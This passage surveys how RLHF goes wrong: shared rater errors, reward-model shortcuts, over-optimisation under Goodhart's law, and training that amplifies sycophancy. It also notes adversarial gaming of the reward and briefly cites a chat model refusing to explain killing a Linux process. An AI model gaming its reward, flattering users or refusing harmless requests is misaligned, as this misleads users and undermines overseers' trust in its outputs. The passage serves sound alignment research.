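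Human judges can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), native Korean speakers with university degrees marked answers from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and an example of an answer worth 5. Two annotators gave the same mark 52.2% of the time, and in 17.1% of cases their marks were more than one point apart. They agreed most often about the worst answers and least often about the best.

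Low agreement can be a nuisance without doing lasting harm, while high agreement can hide a serious error. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each contractor picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two contractors agree on 73% of pairs, each could be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote among five of them would then be right about 97% of the time, because they seldom all make the same mistake. Training a reward model on many comparisons has a similar effect even when only one person labels each pair, since better choices on other pairs outweigh one contractor's mistake.

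But the equation has a second solution, p = 0.16. Contractors who pick the worse answer 84% of the time also agree with each other 73% of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong about 97% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from it which one applies.

Real data probably contain both kinds of pair. Suppose that each contractor has an 84% chance of picking the better response on four pairs in five, but only a 16% chance on the fifth, which contains a confident falsehood that most of them believe. Two contractors still agree 73% of the time. A single contractor is right about 70% of the time and a majority of five about 78%, but no panel of any size can exceed 80%.

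The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study came close to this. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers considered that good. In the experiment on tone, crowdworkers recruited in much the same way still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling the preferences of more people as one way to reduce sycophancy. That should help when a minority of judges share a misconception, but it would make matters worse when most of them do.

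Trust in a confident tone is something people bring to the job, but the job itself could also create shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that contractors' preferences may shift when they work for long periods under stress or with distressing material. They write p_s for the chance that a person in state s, such as rested or strained, prefers answer y to answer y′. The reward model learns from the average over all the states in which people did the labelling:

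$$\bar{p}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose rested contractors choose a frank answer over a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained contractors do so 40% of the time. If strained contractors supply 70% of the labels, the frank answer wins 46% of comparisons, and the reward model will score the soothing one higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change that.

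If strain keeps pushing contractors' judgments in one direction, its effects do not average out, even if each contractor's state is independent of everyone else's. They would average out like other noise if strain pushed different people in different directions, or came and went around an otherwise stable preference. When a team shares conditions such as a deadline, its members' errors can also rise and fall together, so that a thousand of their labels contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

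Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but no data from raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content, and that there is less direct evidence about people who compare answers. Preference datasets often record the time of each label, but they do not reliably identify the rater and usually do not record what that person had read earlier in the day. The companies that run the labelling are therefore best placed to find out whether the effect exists.

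## What errors does the reward model add?

Even if every contractor always picked the better answer, a reward model trained on those choices would still make errors, because it has to score answers that nobody compared.

Accuracy on comparisons held out from training gives only a rough idea of the size of this error. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual figure at 60–75%. Some of the misses are due to disagreement between people, since no model can match two contractors who choose differently. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of pairs. A perfect predictor would have matched about 84% of their individual choices if every pair was equally contested, but only 73% if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy was 72.4%, so it may have fallen about eleven points short of the best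 possible result in the first case, or less than one point short in the second.

### Shortcuts

Comparisons don't record why people chose an answer, so many different scoring rules fit a few tens of thousands of comparisons about equally well. Some of these rules rely on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the chosen answers but aren't the reason people chose them. For example, if the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a network can predict many choices correctly from length alone.

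*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five possible shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority counted as the human choice. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

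The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. The rate was lowest for lists, at around 15%. Each majority came from only three votes, so some of these disagreements are probably due to noise in the human votes, but noise does not explain the direction of the errors. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions and the models favoured them, so the models did more than amplify a human preference.

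The training data suggest how this happened. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference could arise because well-informed answers are often technical. The reward models seem to have generalized from it, scoring answers with jargon higher even when the jargon added nothing.

With sycophancy, the reward models picked the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but in different cases, so they still disagreed with the majority about 40% of the time. Three commercial AI models that compared the answers directly did much worse, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for people.

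Shortcuts do the most damage when they favour the wrong answer. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies how elaborately each is written. The correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs, and the wrong answer is in hard pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters that got 91.3% of the easy pairs right but only 41.3% of the hard ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

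Liu and colleagues tried to fix this during training. They rewrote each preferred answer in a plainer style and checked how much the gap between the two scores changed. If it changed a lot, the model was relying on style for that pair, so they gave the pair less weight. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%, still no better than chance, and an 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.8% to 54.4%. The check has to be repeated during training. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to counteract.

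Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. It rose by about four points for lists and sycophancy, because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the extra examples made the models favour them too little.

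### Changing the words but not the meaning

Swapping a few words for synonyms often changes which of two answers a reward model scores higher, though it should not change which one a person prefers. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading models in ways that should not have changed the ranking, and accuracy sometimes fell well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more stable, including under other kinds of alteration.

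*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a question about when the signatories officially signed the Declaration of Independence. The reward model at first preferred the correct answer, 2 August 1776, to the popular one, 4 July. Its preference flipped after the researchers added a sentence to the correct answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong one calling it helpful and safe. These additions changed more than the wording, since a reader might reasonably take such a warning seriously. In another test, the researchers changed only individual words, choosing those that affected the score most and rewriting them until the preference flipped. This kind of search doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in ordinary text, but training a policy is also a search for whatever raises the score, so it could find them too.

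The same paper proposes a repair that does not retrain the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that become unusually active when a rewording flips a preference. Suppressing these features substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy.

### Over-optimisation

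Training the policy makes modelling error worse by changing the answers that the reward model scores. Suppose the labelled answers are at most 300 words long, and the longer answer in each pair is always better. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better at any length. This does little harm while the policy writes 200-word answers, but training rewards longer ones until the policy writes 2,000 words, far more than in any labelled answer. The score keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

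Researchers had noticed the effect for years, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) with the first systematic study. Having people judge answers at every stage of training was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. This "gold" model had more than 6 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised against a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

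The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R is the gain in gold score, two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own values for both. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

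The KL divergence of best-of-N grows slowly with N, since it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing from 16 answers gives 1.8, and choosing from 12,500 gives only 8.4. Reinforcement learning runs in Coste and colleagues' experiments often went far beyond that, in some cases past 150. However, the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Larger proxies did better. β fell smoothly as Gao and colleagues increased proxy size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the decline in gold score was weaker. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, and in that experiment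 it worked like stopping training early.

The experiment measured only modelling error. The gold model stands in for human judgement, R-human, and nothing in the set-up represents true quality, R*. If the gold model had learned from people to prefer confident falsehoods, a proxy with the same preference would have shown no error. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. They also warned that two reward models may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person, in which case a real proxy could go wrong sooner than theirs did.

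Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

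Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating training as a choice from a pile of answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 log m) better than the average one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of K, the gain cannot exceed

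$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Moving the policy further from its starting point than the data can support brings no extra gain and risks over-optimisation. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted almost as well, but both formulas imply slow progress. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. The researchers used best-of-N and a calculated approximation of reinforcement learning, and they list human preferences and real policy training as what to test next.

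### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Over-optimisation also explains how a reward model can pass its tests and still fail in use. Accuracy is an average over the test answers, but training favours the highest-scoring answers, even rare ones. For example, a reward model might give the right score to every answer except one in 10,000, a piece of nonsense that gets the highest score of all. It would be right on at least 99.98% of random pairs. Best-of-N with 16 answers would almost never include the nonsense, but with 10,000 answers it would select it 63% of the time. In reinforcement learning, if every other answer scores 0 and the nonsense scores 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 produces the nonsense 69% of the time.

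Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to agree with people's choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the finished assistant with separate tests. They tend to assume that progress on one of these means progress on the others, but nobody has shown that it does. One of Lambert and Calandra's examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. A reward model that had learned to give cautious answers high scores could score that refusal highly, even though it doesn't help the user.

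Some errors are harmless and others even help, which further weakens the link between accuracy and results. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how reinforcement learning moves probability between answers. How strongly training reinforces an answer depends on how far its score is above the policy's average and how often the policy already produces it. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect, at least at first. An error can help when a common, mediocre answer would otherwise take up nearly all the probability before the policy discovers a rare, excellent one, which can stall training. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score, it prevents this, and the policy can improve faster than it would with correct scores.

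Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 different reward models each, using a further reward model as the gold standard. The reward models' accuracy had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the improvement after training, and for some language models the correlation was negative. A modified accuracy measure that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

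Benchmarks show in more detail what reward models get wrong. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, a reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would earn 25%. The table compares the paper's highest-scoring reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, with Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge.

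| Area | What the right answer does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Gives a correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Is any of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
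| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They do poorly where the right answer depends on checking something, such as a calculation or every letter of a text. The benchmark's labels come mostly from such checks and from AI judges rather than from people's preferences. A low score can therefore include judging error learned from the training data as well as the reward model's own modelling error.

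Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts results in use. Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. It predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model from the policy. The benchmark probably predicts best-of-N results better because best-of-N only chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning produces new ones.

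Other studies found weak links between reward models' benchmark scores and the results of using them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' tastes, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, but these figures appear to rest on only six reward models. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The accuracy of their verdicts had a correlation of 0.37 with training results, while a stricter measure that also considered whether the reasoning was sound reached 0.95. A model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may pick the wrong one when the policy's writing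 changes.

### Ensembles, KL limits and fresh labels

If a high score is a fluke of one reward model, a second model trained slightly differently may not share it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points and compared three ways of combining their scores. The simplest is the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest of the five, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

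$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)^2$$

Here k is the number of models, R̄ is their average score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four models give one answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But its worst score is 2, and with λ at 0.5 the penalty for disagreement lowers its score from 3 to 1. Both cautious methods would therefore choose the second answer.

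The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-N sampling, both cautious methods prevented over-optimisation, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline in gold score but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

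An ensemble takes more computation than a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation by putting three separate output layers on one network, and reached a gold score similar to that of three full models.

Ensembles help only where their members disagree. If all five models in the example had given the first answer a 7, each of the three methods would have preferred it. Models that learn from the same comparisons can easily pick up the same shortcut. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking is training that raises the score without improving the answers.

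A KL limit takes even less compute, and nearly everyone uses one, but it also rules out good answers that are far from the starting policy.

Fresh labels on the trained policy's answers, which Ziegler and colleagues collected for summaries, deal with the cause of over-optimisation more directly. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

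$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain is βd log k. At the point where the improvement from a single reward model would peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. The formula also implies diminishing returns, since each doubling of the number of stages adds the same gain but requires twice as many rounds of human work.

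None of these repairs is designed to reduce errors in human judgement. Ensembles and fresh labels can at best bring the score closer to that judgement, and a KL limit leaves the score unchanged and only restricts how much the policy can change to raise it. If contractors trust a confident tone, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all give a confident falsehood a high score, so the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero.

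## Would a perfect predictor of preferences be enough?

A reward model with no modelling error would predict exactly how often people choose any answer over any other, even for answers unlike those in its training data, so R-train would equal R-human. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) would disappear, because it came from the gap between a proxy and the judge it imitated. But judging error would remain, so training would still favour whatever people overrate.

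### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He was discussing monetary policy, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies his remark to machines that pursue a badly specified goal. In RLHF, the regularity is people's tendency to choose the better answer, and the pressure comes from training a policy on their choices. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways such a regularity can fail.

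Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Suppose that an answer's rating is the sum of its quality and a judging error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An answer rated 3 points above average is then only 1.5 points better on average, because judging error accounts for the other half of the difference. This is disappointing but not harmful, since the top-rated answer still has the highest expected quality.

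In extremal Goodhart, selection favours answers so extreme that the usual relationship between preference and quality no longer holds. Readers may be right to prefer more detail in ordinary answers, but the most detailed answer a model can produce may contain invented facts. Such failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship can break down suddenly.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause but neither affects the other. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the proxy. This would require a policy that actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, but expected that later ones might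 be able to.

### Three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Quality makes up 60% of each answer's score, and an irrelevant feature that people reward makes up the other 40%. The third answer has a lot of that feature.

| | Chance before training | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
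| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose these scores reproduce the judges' choices exactly. The judges then choose answer 1 over answer 2 about 53.5% of the time, and answer 3 over answer 1 about 50.5% of the time. They look like good judges because, when the untrained model writes two different answers, most judges prefer the better one in 92% of cases, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.88.

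The best policy under a KL penalty again weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means harder training, and π_t for the resulting policy:

| t | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
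| 80 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 320 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 0.64 | 0.42 |

At first, training mainly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, which improves quality. Once answer 2 is almost gone, the score can rise only if answer 3 replaces answer 1. Quality peaks at a t of about 29, drops below its starting value at about 121 and approaches 0.4. Best-of-N sampling follows the same pattern. Quality is highest when the developer chooses from four answers, and choosing from 19 or more gives worse results than taking the first answer.

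A t of 160 means a β of about 0.006. This penalty is very weak because the judges in the example have such mild preferences. If all the scores were ten times as large, the judges would choose answer 3 over answer 1 in 55% of comparisons, and quality would fall to 0.65 at a β of about 0.06. At that point, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 1.6, less than that of best-of-16 sampling.

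### From biased choices to biased answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out in general when training increases an unwanted behaviour. Let g(x, y) measure the behaviour. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. After training, the average of g is the old average with each answer weighted by exp(tr), divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old average gives

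$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{\,t r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\,t r}\big]}$$

Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that the starting model's answers with the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those without it. A related result is that, at any point in training, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and the score among the policy's current answers. This explains the turning point in Gans's example. The covariance between quality and score is positive while answer 2 is common, reaches zero at the peak, and then becomes negative.

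For weak training, exp(tr) is close to 1 + tr, and the condition becomes simpler. If the starting model agrees with the false claim with probability p, and agreeing answers have an average score r̄₁ and correcting answers r̄₀, then

$$\text{change in agreement} \;\approx\; t\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the average rewards the mean reward gap. If a model agrees half the time and the gap is 0.2, training with β at 1 would raise its rate of agreement to about 55%.

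Stronger training can reverse the direction, because as t increases, the weight exp(tr) grows fastest for the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak training favours them. At a t of 0.5, agreement rises from 50% to 60%. At a t of 2, it falls to 3%, because the few high-scoring corrections now carry most of the weight. Rare flattering answers with very high scores would have the opposite effect.

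Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), so

$$\text{change in } g \;=\; N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

When the highest-scoring of N answers is chosen, only the order of the scores matters, and if N is large, the chosen answer almost always comes from near the top of the ranking. If 20% of all answers agree with the user, but 50% of the top-scoring 1% do, spread evenly within that group, then the highest-scoring of 500 answers will agree with the user about half the time.

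The last step traces the gap in scores back to the judges. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer y₁ and a correcting answer y₀ can create such a gap. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias as the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer in these mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If judges' choices fit that model, and the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any scoring rule, the mean reward gap is exactly B. These assumptions rule out modelling error, so the resulting sycophancy comes entirely from the judges.

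B can be negative even when people choose agreement more often than not. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so blatant that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. A negative B offers little protection in practice, because training quickly eliminates the blatant answers and keeps the subtle ones. Agreement therefore becomes more common at any β below about 10, and developers typically use much smaller values.

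When choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap and B can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough B guarantees a positive gap, which means a tilt towards agreement. If the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a B above 0.22 is enough. A B of 0.22 corresponds to choosing the agreeing answer about 55.5% of the time.

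They suggest that a judge with such a bias might choose the more supportive answer out of sympathy for the user, or because the judge shares the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, letting users rate the answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic models than using separate judges. They do not test this conjecture.

### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human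 comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the rest, answers that corrected the user generally scored higher, so the same reward model can discourage sycophancy on one question and encourage it on another.

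The researchers then used best-of-N sampling with a different language model. On prompts where the scores had favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic. On the other prompts, it made the answer less sycophantic, as the theory predicts. The language model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

The test is better evidence for the link between scores and behaviour than for the link between judges and scores. The reward models had modelling errors of their own, and the researchers did not measure the bias B of the people who labelled the data. The instructions may also have made agreeing answers sound more confident or encouraging, and reward models may favour that tone regardless of agreement. Not every prompt contains a false belief either; one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

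### How bad can it get?

In Gans's example, quality cannot fall below 0.4, because no answer is worse than that. Whether training can do more damage in other cases depends on what the judges miss and how extreme their errors can be.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a machine that maximises a measure of only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the machine reaches an optimum, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce one further to improve the measure.

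One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but measure only the first two. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the measured attributes at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. Continuing until the measured attributes are as high as possible leaves about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

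The loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or requires more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under these conditions no choice of measured attributes, and no method of optimising them, prevents the loss.

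For a reward model, an omitted attribute is anything that affects an answer's quality but not people's choices, such as the accuracy of a claim that nobody checks. The theorem assumes optimisation without limit, which a KL penalty is meant to prevent. It also assumes that improving the measured attributes eventually uses up something that the omitted ones need. That is plausible when an honest caveat makes an answer less attractive, but fixing a spelling mistake need not involve such a trade-off.

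Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to benefit from an incomplete measure. If the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every improvement in a suitably chosen measure is a real improvement. People can also update the measure regularly so that it always covers what matters most at the time, provided that the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing. Both approaches need someone who can tell how the attributes are changing, so they are hard to apply to errors that judges cannot see.

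Extreme errors create a different problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error under control. The answer depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

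If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a hundred answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Achieving the same gain with errors above a million requires a divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance of an error larger than x were e^(−x), which is not a heavy tail, producing errors above 1,000 once in a hundred answers would require a divergence of about 10.

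When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score while staying almost identical to the starting model and giving answers that are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find one. They think training is likely to do so when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level, because a policy can then raise its score more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

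They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for sequences of words with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible text, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the errors.

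A perfect predictor of human choices would probably not have heavy tails either. If people choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the preferred option wins at most 95% of comparisons, so the log-odds for a pair cannot exceed about 2.9. Heavy tails are more likely in other rewards, such as the profits of a trading program. But ordinary over-optimisation can still happen when the range of scores is limited, as it does in Gans's example, where scores differ by at most 0.16.

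El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where over-optimising is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. Which one occurs depends on the tail of the difference between the measure and the goal. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises it, optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. These results hold for particular families of distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) extends the classification to errors that depend on the goal, as judging errors probably do.

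*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) warns more broadly that unless people supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting measure will cause a catastrophe. The paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law: with any amount of information, however small, some measure gives better results than the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, provided that the choice of policy makes a difference.

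### When preference training helps

If the score equals true quality, training at any strength raises average quality, unless all the answers were already equally good. Gans's proof requires only that better answers receive larger weights, so it also applies to any score that ranks the answers correctly. Judges can therefore overstate small differences or understate large ones without making training harmful.

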